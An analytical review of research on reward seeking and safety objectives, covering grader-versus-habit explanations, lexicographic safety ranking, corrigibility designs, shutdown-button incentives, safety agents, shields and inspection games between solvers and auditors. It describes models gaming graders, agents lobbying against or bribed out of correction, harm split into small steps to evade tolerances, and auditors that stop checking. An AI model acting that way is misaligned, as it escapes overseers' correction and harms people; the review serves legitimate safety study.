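There are two main explanations for why a policy behaves well in chat but badly elsewhere. On the *grader explanation*, the policy responds to signs of what a grader will reward, so it behaves well where safety earns reward. On the *habit explanation*, which doesn't require the policy to represent a grader, training ties behaviours to the kinds of prompt where the policy learned them, and these habits carry over unevenly to similar prompts.

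Comparing chat with coding can't show whether a model misbehaves out of habit or because it expects a reward, since the format and the scoring change together. Misconduct that earns nothing is more informative. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and no other dish did. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a person bored on a fishing trip and 0% of the time to one bored on a road trip. Nothing about a fishing trip suggests that anyone will reward bad advice. The Python-string cue worked in much the same way, as did the inoculation prompts with their meaning reversed. These results favour the habit explanation, as does the research sabotage in Anthropic's 2025 study.

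Hacker-Opus favours the grader explanation, since adding a grader to the same kind of request changed the answer. This evidence isn't decisive, because the hacking environments presumably often included a visible grader, and the model could have learned to associate a habit with graders as easily as with fish. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* has the same difficulty. It describes pushing the internal activations of Qwen3.6-27B towards the idea that a machine, not a person, would grade its answer. This changed how the model behaved on tests of violence, falsehoods and reward hacking, but the paper describes the interpretation of this result as uncertain.

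A better test is how a policy adapts to new situations. A policy that tracks reward should look for new ways to get it, while a policy with a set of habits should mostly repeat old exploits. Hacker-Opus carried out long attacks suited to each simulation, which is hard to explain as habit. Yudelson and Ivanov's models usually tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, they rarely searched the files for the reward function, though they gamed it successfully when they did.

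The most direct test is to change what a model believes its grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. OpenAI has developed a test of this kind using synthetic documents. To check that it works, OpenAI researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could identify which of these each version was trained to please. A comment on *RL creates split personas* that describes this work notes that the method can compare one authority's influence with another's but can't measure how strongly a model seeks reward overall.

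OpenAI also found that o3 and later models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training continued. That makes the grader explanation more plausible for heavily trained models, but some people who use such models daily aren't convinced. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* that training leaves models with miscellaneous habits rather than a robust pursuit of reward. One person replied that this is empirically wrong, citing growing evidence across models.

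The evidence so far suggests that each explanation fits different models. Habits better explain the models trained on insecure code or poisonous recipes, and Yudelson and Ivanov's hackers. Hacker-Opus looks much more like a policy that tracks the grader. An experiment could separate the two explanations by scoring safety on some coding tasks and only success on some chat tasks, then testing each format with and without signs of a grader. Behaviour that followed the format would support the habit explanation, while behaviour that followed what the grader appeared to reward would support the grader explanation.

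The answer affects how far a developer can trust broader safety training. If habits are the cause, adding safety scores to a wide range of agent tasks should help on similar tasks. If the policy tracks the grader, the same training may teach it only that this grader rewards safe behaviour. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that this lesson might not carry over to real use, where there may be no clear grader.

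## Ranking safety strictly above the task

Adding safety scores to more tasks still leaves safety competing with task reward on each of them. A developer can end that competition by ranking the two, so that task reward decides only between policies that are equally safe. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected safety, such as its expected harm with a minus sign, and let $J_2(\pi)$ be its expected task reward. The ranked objective selects policies in two stages:

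$$\Pi_1=\{\pi : J_1(\pi)=\max_{\pi'} J_1(\pi')\},\qquad \Pi_2=\{\pi\in\Pi_1 : J_2(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_1} J_2(\pi')\}$$

$\Pi_1$ contains the safest policies, and $\Pi_2$ contains those among them with the highest task reward. A policy in $\Pi_2$ is *lexicographically optimal*. A third objective would narrow $\Pi_2$ in the same way.

Ranking safety strictly above the task requires no threshold, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance how safe a policy can be in a given environment. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to prefer ranking to a limit on harm, and provides two families of algorithms for training policies this way.

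### Learning a ranked objective

In the value-based version, the agent keeps a separate estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the total it can expect on each objective $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. To choose an action, it first discards any whose safety estimate is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below the best. It then compares the remaining actions on task reward, with the same tolerance.

Suppose a driving agent can brake, slow down or speed up, with safety estimates of −0.100, −0.105 and −0.300 and task estimates of 1, 4 and 9. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent discards speeding up and chooses to slow down. With no tolerance, it would brake. Some tolerance is necessary because the estimates come from noisy samples, so two equally safe actions almost never get exactly equal estimates. Without a tolerance, the choice between them would almost always depend on noise instead of task reward.

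Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions, a gap that developers rarely know. As printed, that condition can't be met when two actions are equally safe, because their gap is zero and the tolerance must be positive. But task reward matters only when actions tie on safety, so the intended bound is presumably the smallest gap above zero.

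The policy-gradient version adjusts a neural network directly, in two stages. The first trains the policy on safety and records the level it reaches. The second raises task reward while keeping safety within a small tolerance of that level. A multiplier enforces this constraint, as in Safe RLHF, but the limit comes from the training process instead of the developer. Both stages run at once, with a slower learning rate for the lower-ranked objective, and the tolerance shrinks towards zero. Each update therefore optimizes a weighted sum of the two objectives, with weights that change during training.

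This version has the same guarantees as the single-reward algorithm it builds on. If that algorithm finds only a *local* optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, the ranked version might settle on a policy that is safer than similar ones but not the safest overall. Neither version guarantees safe behaviour during learning.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods, running each ten times in three simulated environments. RCPO limits the average cost, AproPO bounds both cost and reward, and VaR_AC limits the chance of a large cost.

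| Environment | Safety | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart that should stay in a safe region | All good except VaR_AC | Among the safer methods, value-based ranking earned the most and policy-gradient ranking the least |
| Crossing a grid with unsafe squares and occasional random moves | Value-based ranking was safest and AproPO did poorly | Value-based ranking earned **nothing**, and policy-gradient ranking earned the most |
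| Driving through a busy junction | All about as bad as a random driver | One policy-gradient ranking method and RCPO earned the most |

On the grid, the value-based agent may have behaved as strict priority requires. If every route to the goal adds some risk of a random step onto an unsafe square, the safest policy is to stay away from the goal. But the policy-gradient agents had the same objective and reached the goal about as safely as RCPO, so the value-based agent may instead have failed to learn.

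At the junction, no method learned to avoid collisions, and the ranked agents improved their task reward instead. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. That description is hard to accept for a car, because a developer who ranked avoiding collisions first would want the car to stay parked if it couldn't avoid them.

### The assumption behind a single reward

A result in the theory of rational choice explains when a single reward number is enough. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles amount to maximizing the expected value of one number if they meet four conditions:

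- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Shakerinava and colleagues drop the continuity axiom. Suppose a delivery can take one hour or two, and the faster option carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Continuity implies that some probability above zero, perhaps one in a trillion, is small enough to accept for the faster delivery. Someone who refuses that trade at every probability above zero violates continuity, and no single number can represent their preferences.

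Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences meeting the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms other than continuity amount to maximizing a ranked list of expected values. Shakerinava and colleagues show that if one outcome is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable, the list needs only two entries. The first is the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second is the expected utility when it doesn't happen. They extend the result to sequences of events, assuming that past events don't affect preferences about future ones.

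Ranked rewards are coherent, but that doesn't show that anyone should want them. Most people will drive to a shop for a minor convenience, even though the trip slightly raises the chance that somebody dies. A single number with a very large penalty for death may describe their preferences better.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, under a ranked objective, some policy is best from every starting state and doesn't need to randomise. A limit on harm guarantees neither property. The proof requires a discount below 1 on every objective, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover their model with one unacceptable outcome, which doesn't discount the probability of harm. The result may well extend to that model.

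### What strict priority costs

Under strict priority, any safety gain outweighs any task gain. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their objective with a small map in which each risky square adds the same 10% chance of harm. Routes on this map often tie on safety, and the task reward then determines which one is chosen. A learned cost model, by contrast, gives nearly every answer a different score, so ranking that score first is close to ignoring the task. If a thorough answer has a cost of 0.01312 and a useless one has a cost of 0.01311, strict priority selects the useless one.

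Ranking safety strictly first also means that training will accept any loss in task reward for even a tiny gain in the safety score. If the honesty reward that led Claude Mythos Preview to add more and more caveats had ranked first, the best response would have included every caveat that raised the score at all, even if the answer became unreadable.

A tolerance softens this, because small differences in safety no longer decide the choice. But it also lets harm accumulate. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance $\tau$ and discount $\gamma$, the value-based algorithm ends up at most

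$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

below the best achievable safety. With a discount of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 permits a total loss of 1, which is a hundred times the tolerance. The reason is that each safety estimate assumes the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step onwards. The agent can use the full tolerance now, and then use it again at every later step.

A policy can exploit the per-step tolerance by splitting one large harm into many small ones. Suppose each customer record an agent leaks adds 0.01 to the measured harm. Leaking 1,000 records at once adds 10, so the agent rejects that action. Leaking one record at each of 1,000 steps stays within the tolerance every time. If each leak brings any task reward, the agent chooses to leak, because harm within the tolerance does not count against an action. Even a badly chosen penalty would reduce the reward for every record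 leaked. The policy-gradient version is less vulnerable because it applies the tolerance to the total, which makes it more like a limit on expected harm.

### Nayebi's five objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses ranking to aim for *corrigibility*, meaning that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The basic setting is a one-round game in which an assistant can act at once and bypass its off switch, propose an action and wait for a human's approval, or shut itself down. Neither the assistant nor the human sees the whole situation. The assistant receives five scores, listed here with illustrative weights.

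| Rank | Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Deference** | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or shutting itself down | 34 |
| 2 | **Switch access** | Minus the change in the expected chance that the off switch works | 23 |
| 3 | **Truthfulness** | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| 4 | **Low impact** | Minus the average change in a set of other goals, from 0 to −1 | 21 |
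| 5 | **Task reward** | Usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ | 1 |

The low-impact score adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. The assistant maximizes the weighted sum of all five scores, with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5>0$ that also satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

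Here $c$ is the smallest impact penalty that the guarantee has to rule out. The example weights assume that $B=1$ and $c=0.1$.

The first inequality comes from comparing what the assistant loses and gains by acting without approval. Its deference score falls from +1 to −1, a loss of $2\alpha_1$, or 68. It could gain at most $2\alpha_3$ on truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ on impact and $2B\alpha_5$ on the task, a total of 67, so acting without approval is never worthwhile.

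This is an ordinary weighted sum, and the ranking comes entirely from the gaps between the weights. It holds only when a violation is large enough. A lie always lowers the total by 44, more than the task can ever add. But an impact penalty of 0.05 lowers it by only 1.05, so the assistant would incur that penalty for a task gain of 2.

Nayebi motivates the five scores with a proof that no single reward function can secure corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, an agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice what it could otherwise earn, and the reward favours some catastrophes. Yet the five scores also add up to a single number, which the agent maximizes, and the one-round game offers no way to tamper with it. Any protection must therefore come from what the scores measure and what the game allows, rather than from how many scores there are.

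### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers one round with perfect scores. Every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, makes only true statements, minimizes its impact, and is as useful as those constraints allow. Nayebi also shows that the human benefits on average, or at least doesn't lose, under two assumptions: the human switches the assistant off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and shutdown itself has an expected value of at least zero. But the guarantee requires the assistant to ask permission for everything, which would be a serious burden for an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

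A second theorem allows for errors. It bounds the chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an excessive impact by

$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

The $\Delta$s are the safety margins left by the three inequalities. The first error measures how far the policy falls short of the best one, and the second is the largest error in the total score. Damage to the off switch isn't on the list of failures, though a designer can add the switch to the goals that the low-impact score protects.

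The bound guarantees a low failure rate only if the safety scores are very accurate. Larger weights widen the margins, but they also magnify every error in the scores. Suppose each of the four safety scores can be wrong by $e$ in the same direction. With $c=0.1$, no choice of weights brings the bound below $160e$. To guarantee a failure rate below 1%, each score would have to be accurate to about 0.00006, on scales that run up to 1, in every possible situation.

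A third theorem extends the result to many rounds, and its conditions are even harder to meet. Each margin must be larger than

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

The margin $\Delta_3$ is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, and the sum in brackets is always larger than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, which requires a discount $\gamma$ below 1/9. For such an agent, an event two steps away counts for about 1% of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests that wider gaps could allow discounts closer to 1, but scaling up the safety weights raises both sides of the condition.

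The bound on failure also grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$, which is more than 9, with each round. Over ten rounds, this growth multiplies the error by over 400 million, so the theorem doesn't rule out any failure rate unless the scores are practically perfect. The guarantee of net benefit also requires the worst safe round to be at least as valuable as the best possible one. The single-round result is meaningful, but under these conditions the theorem guarantees very little for agents that work over many rounds.

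### Checking an agent that someone has altered

The third theorem also assumes that every new agent the assistant creates inherits the five objectives. If an attacker rewrites them, somebody has to check the altered agent, and Nayebi proves that no method can do this correctly for every agent. Suppose a method could always determine whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program, we could build an agent that runs the program and violates corrigibility only if the program finishes. Checking that agent would show whether the program ever finishes, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

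The result applies to a single method for all possible agents over unlimited time. It doesn't prevent a developer from proving that one particular agent is safe. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi claims that a randomised test can efficiently decide whether an agent's chance of misbehaving is exactly zero.

This claim seems too strong as stated. An agent could guess the solution to a hard puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess was right. The test would then reveal whether the puzzle had a solution, and most computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can do this for all such puzzles. Sampling can at best show that misbehaviour is rare. If an agent misbehaves once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it 99.9% of the time.

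### Does hacking risk move into evaluation?

Nayebi argues that, because the weights fix the priority order, the design reduces safety to the standard machine-learning problem of estimating the five scores accurately. On this view, the remaining risk of reward hacking comes from errors in those estimates.

Ranking safety strictly above the task guards against one important failure. If the truthfulness score correctly identifies a lie, no task reward within the allowed range can make up for it. A developer who guesses the weights can't be sure of that.

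But the same weights also increase the reward for exploiting mistakes in the safety scores. In the example, a lie that the truthfulness checker misses earns 44 more than one it catches, while task reward varies by only 2. Moving the risk into evaluation helps little if training then pushes hardest on the evaluators. Nayebi's abstract also describes the errors as mean-squared, which is a kind of average, whereas the theorems limit the largest error in any situation. The difference matters because optimisation tends to find rare mistakes, as it did with the arithmetic checker's "python" loophole.

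The rule itself also leaves some risk, because an assistant gets full marks for truthfulness if it says nothing or mentions only the facts in favour of its proposal. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch either omission. Nayebi suggests using an ordinary learned reward for the task score, which will overrate some actions. The assistant could then score highest by giving a hurried supervisor a misleading selection of true statements.

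The other suggested measurements raise similar doubts. Nayebi proposes measuring deference by the probability that a language model assigns to the token that ends its output. That probability reflects how readily the model stops writing, which may have little to do with whether it waits for permission before deleting a file. The paper's results are theorems about idealised scores, so they don't establish what a policy trained on these measurements would learn.

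### Cancelling the incentive to resist

An earlier design for corrigibility removes the agent's incentive to resist correction instead of outweighing it. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gains 2 points for each petrol car it builds and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public decides against petrol cars and presses a button, after which the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. The agent can delay the press by building nine cars in a step instead of ten and using the spare capacity to lobby.

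Without a safety layer, the agent lobbied whenever it had any influence at all. Holtman's layer pays the agent a correction when the button is pressed:

$$V(\text{old reward})-V(\text{new reward})$$

Each $V$ is the total the agent could expect from that point on under the given reward. If future production is worth 170 under the old reward and 85 under the new one, the agent receives the difference of 85 at the press, so it ends up with 170 whether or not the press happens. It therefore has no reason to delay or hasten the press, and in the simulations it stopped lobbying at every level of influence tested.

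This approach doesn't need a bound on task reward or carefully spaced weights, but it does need accurate values, which Holtman's simulated agent has because its model of its world is perfect. Errors in those values would probably bring the lobbying back. When Holtman tried to balance the rewards by hand, the agent delayed the button press if the later reward for electric cars was too low and hastened it if the reward was too high. The layer also cancels only the effect of the change in reward. The agent still pressed or disabled the button when doing so happened to raise production by 1%.

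Holtman then tested whether the agent would keep its safety layer when a visitor offered it free petrol cars to remove it. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, and the agent then refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. Each car is worth 2, so about 5,000 cars offset the penalty. If the task reward on offer has no upper limit, a large enough offer can outweigh any finite penalty.

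Holtman points out that a very high penalty would also lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely events such as meteorite strikes, and to give in to threats that are barely credible. Suppose someone demands two cars, worth 4 to the agent, and otherwise threatens to rewrite its reward. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent does better to hand over the cars even if the threat has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real, because the expected loss from refusing is 5. Under strict priority, any chance above zero would make the agent hand over any number of cars.

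### When a finite penalty is enough

A finite penalty gives the same result as strict priority if the penalty for the smallest possible violation exceeds the largest possible gain in task reward. In the example with three policies, any penalty above 5 per percentage point of harm selected the harmless policy C, as strict priority did. This worked because there were only two other policies, and neither caused only a tiny amount of harm.

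Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, apply this reasoning to an agent that can ask for help. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both receive the same reward, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each unsafe action, a cost $c_{\text{ask}}$ for asking and a cost $c_{\text{over}}$ for overseeing. If some combination of policies is perfectly safe, every unsafe combination scores worse than it when

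$$\lambda>\frac{c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,m}$$

If the two costs add up to 0.5, the discount is 0.9 and the margin $m$ is 0.05, the penalty has to exceed 100.

Asking and overseeing at every step lowers the total score by at most $(c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}})/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 in this example, so a perfectly safe pair can't score below −5. Under the margin assumption, any pair that is ever unsafe has an expected discounted total of at least $m$ violations. Such a pair therefore loses at least $m\lambda = 0.05\lambda$, which is more than 5 once $\lambda$ is above 100.

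The margin is the weak point because it excludes policies that rarely do anything dangerous. A policy that takes a dangerous action with a probability of one in a million has a total far below 0.05. No positive margin covers every policy if policies may randomise freely. A margin does exist if they can't randomise and the world is finite, but it may be tiny. For example, a single violation after 100 steps counts for only about 0.00003 at a discount of 0.9, so the formula requires a penalty of nearly 190,000. A much lower penalty is often enough, because the reward lost by asking at step 100 shrinks by the same factor as the penalty for the violation.

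The required penalty also stays low because the reward includes nothing for completing the task, so only the costs of asking and overseeing are weighed against safety. If the agent could also earn up to 10 per step from its task, the same argument would require a penalty above 2,100 instead of 100. Without a limit on task reward, no penalty would be high enough, as with Holtman's bribes.

Overman and Bayati tested a penalty of 50 for safety violations in a gridworld with lava, with penalties of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. At a discount of 0.99, and ignoring a small per-step penalty, the formula would justify the penalty of 50 only if every unsafe pair of policies averaged more than 0.4 discounted violations. This condition didn't hold because the trained policies could randomise. Even so, in tests where both players always took their most likely action, violations fell from about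 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations. The agent and the simulated human each intervened on about 28% of steps.

In a second experiment, two language models played the agent and the human in simulated office and household tasks, with training that rewarded completing the task and penalized harm. After training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of risky decision points and only 3.9% of safe ones. Nayebi's assistant would have asked at all of them, because it receives its highest-weighted score for waiting and is not penalized for using the human's time.

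## Giving safety to a second agent

In Overman and Bayati's oversight game, both players share one reward. A developer can instead train one agent on task reward alone and another on safety alone, so that neither has to weigh safety against the task. But each agent's best response now depends on what the other does, and the task agent has little reason to be careful if the safety agent reliably rescues it.

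### DESTA

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, describe an early version of this split, which they first proposed in 2021. A *Task Agent* and a *Safety Agent* control the same system, such as a simulated spacecraft. At every step, both propose an action. The Safety Agent sees the Task Agent's proposal and either lets it through or substitutes its own. If $a_t$ is the action that the system carries out, the two agents maximize

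$$\text{Task Agent: } \mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\qquad\quad \text{Safety Agent: } -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\big(L(s_t,a_t)+c\,I_t\big)$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $L$ is the safety cost and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The indicator $I_t$ is 1 when the Safety Agent intervenes and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a fixed penalty per intervention, applied only to the Safety Agent.

The penalty $c$ for each intervention keeps the Safety Agent from taking over permanently. The Safety Agent's best response is to intervene whenever that lowers the expected future safety cost by more than $c$. In one test, $c$ was 5 and stepping into an unsafe zone had a 50% chance of incurring a safety cost of 100, so preventing the step lowered the expected cost by 50. Under the same rule, the Safety Agent would allow an action with a 4% chance of that cost, because preventing it would lower the expected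 cost by only 4. If every such action needs its own intervention, the Safety Agent allows them all, and the harm adds up as it does with a per-step tolerance.

For any fixed Task Agent, Mguni and colleagues prove that a standard iterative calculation finds the Safety Agent's best response, and that a form of learning from experience converges to it. A further theorem covers simple approximations and limits their error to about 7 times the smallest possible when the discount is 0.99. These results don't show that the two agents will converge when both learn at the same time. In the theory, the Safety Agent decides when to intervene by comparing two value estimates. Learning those estimates alongside the decision rule proved unstable, so Mguni and colleagues trained a separate policy to make this decision in their experiments.

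In the unsafe-zone test, reaching the goal earned 100 points, each step lost 5, and the best safe route earned 70. DESTA learned that route faster than six other methods. Mguni and colleagues report that the others went through the unsafe zone because it offered a higher reward. But a shortcut could save at most six steps, worth 30 points, while entering one unsafe location incurred an average safety cost of 50. Subtracting the full safety cost from the reward would therefore have favoured the safe route too. Three of the other methods subtracted a scaled version of that cost, so their failure may come from a weak penalty or poor training rather than from using a single reward.

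DESTA also had the lowest safety cost in two standard benchmarks. In Lunar Lander, where the craft had to stay within a horizontal band, DESTA had the best overall score across five training runs. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid with dangerous squares. The Safety Agent intervened most often near the start, where a step down led into danger.

### Shields and recovery policies

An older approach calculates the interventions in advance instead of learning them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with a formal safety rule, such as "never cross the cliff edge", and a simplified model of the environment. They use these to compute a *shield*, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action it chooses. The shield acts early enough to prevent a violation, for example by slowing a car long before the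 cliff, but otherwise interferes as little as possible. It guarantees that the agent will follow the rule only if the model includes everything dangerous that the real environment can do.

Calculating a full shield takes a lot of computation in a large environment. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead examines only the near future while the agent is moving. It estimates each action's chance of breaking the safety rule within a set number of steps, and blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one. With its strictness parameter at 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest, so the limit is 4% when the safest action has a 2% risk and 60% when it has a 30% risk. The designer can tighten the parameter in critical situations so that only the safest action is allowed. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) builds the shield from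 the agent's own disasters, and notes that an inaccurate shield may block actions that are both safe and optimal.

Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no formal model. It first trains a network on recorded accidents to estimate how likely an action is to lead to an accident. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over from the task policy. The estimates may be poor in situations unlike the recorded accidents. DESTA, which came a year later, skips this initial training and replaces the risk threshold with a penalty for intervening.

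### Relying on rescue

Suppose a delivery robot shares a corridor with people. It earns 6 per trip by driving slowly and 10 by driving fast, but one fast trip in five ends in a collision that damages the robot and reduces that trip's reward to −30. Driving fast earns an average of $0.8\times10-0.2\times30=2$ per trip, so the best response is to drive slowly.

If we add a Safety Agent that always brakes in time, the robot earns 8 instead of 10 on trips where the agent brakes, because braking delays it. Driving fast now averages $0.8\times10+0.2\times8=9.6$, which makes it the robot's best response. The Safety Agent prevents every collision, but it also removes the robot's reason to drive slowly. If somebody later switches the Safety Agent off, the robot will crash on one trip in five. If collisions hurt only people and didn't reduce the task reward, the robot would drive fast with or without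 a Safety Agent.

Penalizing the robot for each intervention can restore its incentive to drive slowly. With a penalty of $k$, driving fast earns an average reward of $9.6-0.2k$, so driving slowly is better once $k$ exceeds 18. But the robot can also avoid the penalty by gaming whatever signal triggers the brakes.

DESTA's Task Agent receives no such penalty, and its objective even includes the task reward from the Safety Agent's action. The training data record only the action the system carried out, so after an override the Task Agent learns nothing about the action it proposed. It may keep proposing a dangerous action because it never experiences the result. Recovery RL goes further by recording the outcome of a rescue as if the task policy's proposal had produced it.

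Alshiekh and colleagues recognise that if a shield corrects unsafe choices without punishing them, those choices can be part of the agent's optimal policy, so the shield has to stay on after training. That is acceptable if the shield can't fail or be switched off. Mguni and colleagues didn't test their Task Agent alone after joint training. In one experiment, though, the Task Agent was a route planner that ignored safety and always took the shortest path. The combined system did very well, but without the Safety Agent the planner would go straight through the unsafe zone.

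### The inspection game

A safety agent that responds to reward may also stop doing its job. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides whether to check the answers. The auditor also learns, unlike a judge with fixed behaviour. The paper models the pair as an *inspection game*, which economists have applied to tax evasion and arms control.

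Suppose the solver gains 1 by cheating if nobody checks. If the auditor checks, the solver loses that gain and pays a fine of 4. When the auditor checks with probability $p$, cheating is worth

$$(1-p)\times1-p\times4=1-5p$$

more than honesty. Cheating therefore pays if the auditor checks less than 20% of the time. Now suppose an audit costs the auditor 0.1 and catching a cheat earns it 1. Auditing pays if the solver cheats more than 10% of the time.

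If the solver never cheats, the auditor does best to stop checking, but then the solver gains by cheating. If the solver always cheats, the auditor does best to check every time, and then the solver loses by cheating. In the only *equilibrium*, where each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's, the auditor checks 20% of the time and the solver cheats 10% of the time.

| Fine | Cost of an audit | Answers audited | Answers that cheat | Answers that cheat undetected |
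|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 9 | 0.1 | **10%** | 10% | **9%** |
| 4 | 0.05 | 20% | **5%** | **4%** |

Raising the fine to 9 halves the auditing, because less of it is now needed to make the solver indifferent between cheating and answering honestly. The rate of cheating stays the same, so slightly more of it goes undetected. That rate depends only on the auditor's rewards. It falls if the auditor loses less reward per audit, and rises if the auditor is punished for false alarms. If each audit of an honest answer took an extra 0.5 from the auditor's reward, cheating would rise to 40%.

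Economists and political scientists call this the *paradox of penalties*. It holds only partly for people, since in laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, higher fines reduced inspection but also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. The paradox also depends on the order of moves. If the developer could commit the auditor in advance to checking 21% of answers, cheating would be unprofitable.

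Learning systems may never reach the equilibrium, because small changes in one agent's policy keep changing the other's best response. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose adjusting both agents' rewards during training to keep the solver honest without constant auditing.

### Training a solver and an auditor

The researchers tested the idea with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a solver and an auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. The researchers then ran the program against a set of known tests.

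Training lasted 80 rounds. After each round, the researchers scored the pair on other problems, using values chosen to represent what a designer wants:

- 1 for a correct program
- 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches
- 0.1 for abstaining
- −0.3 for a false alarm
- −1 for a wrong program that the auditor misses

A controller used these scores to choose one of eight reward tables for the next round. It favoured tables that had worked well but sometimes tried ones whose performance was less certain.

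With adaptive rewards, the share of samples that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Three versions with fixed rewards barely changed that share. The solver's rewards explain much of the difference. The averages in the last row weight each table by how many rounds the controller used it.

| Training | Wrong programs at the end | Solver's reward for a wrong program that the auditor misses | Solver's reward for abstaining |
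|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 62.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents, yes/no rewards | 60.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents, default rewards | 59.8% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both agents, adaptive rewards | **28.6%** | about 0.02 on average | about 0.17 on average |

In the first three rows, the solver can't lose by guessing unless an auditor catches its mistakes, because a wrong program otherwise earns as much as abstaining and a correct one earns 1. With yes/no rewards, even a caught mistake isn't penalized. The default rewards subtract 1 for a caught mistake, but the auditor soon stopped checking, and midway through training it abstained 99.7% of the time.

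Agarwal and colleagues attribute this collapse to the inspection game, arguing that the auditor lost its incentive once correct programs became common. That explanation is doubtful, because about 60% of samples were still wrong programs at the end. A simpler explanation is that auditing was hard. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong, and the auditor catches a fifth of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the correct ones. Under the default rewards, it would average 0.008 by writing tests, even if every test were valid, and 0.02 by abstaining. Each invalid test lowers its reward by another 2.

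It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight tables in 8 to 11 of the 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their values differed by less than 0.02. Random switching, or one fixed table with the average rewards, might have done as well, but the experiments tested neither.

The solver's caution was at least selective. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of those where it would have abstained and on 58% of all problems. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining abstained 97.5% of the time. This was far from optimal, since attempting a problem has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above 10%. A likely cause is that a GRPO group provides no training signal once every answer in it is an abstention.

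Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test close to removing the safety agent, in which they paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. The final solver scored 0.213 on the designer's values with its own auditor and 0.176 with the auditor from the start of training. An early solver with the final auditor scored only 0.085. Much of the improvement therefore came from the solver, which had lost reward for caught mistakes and learned to abstain. This fits the argument for penalizing the task agent, though nobody tested the same system without the penalty.

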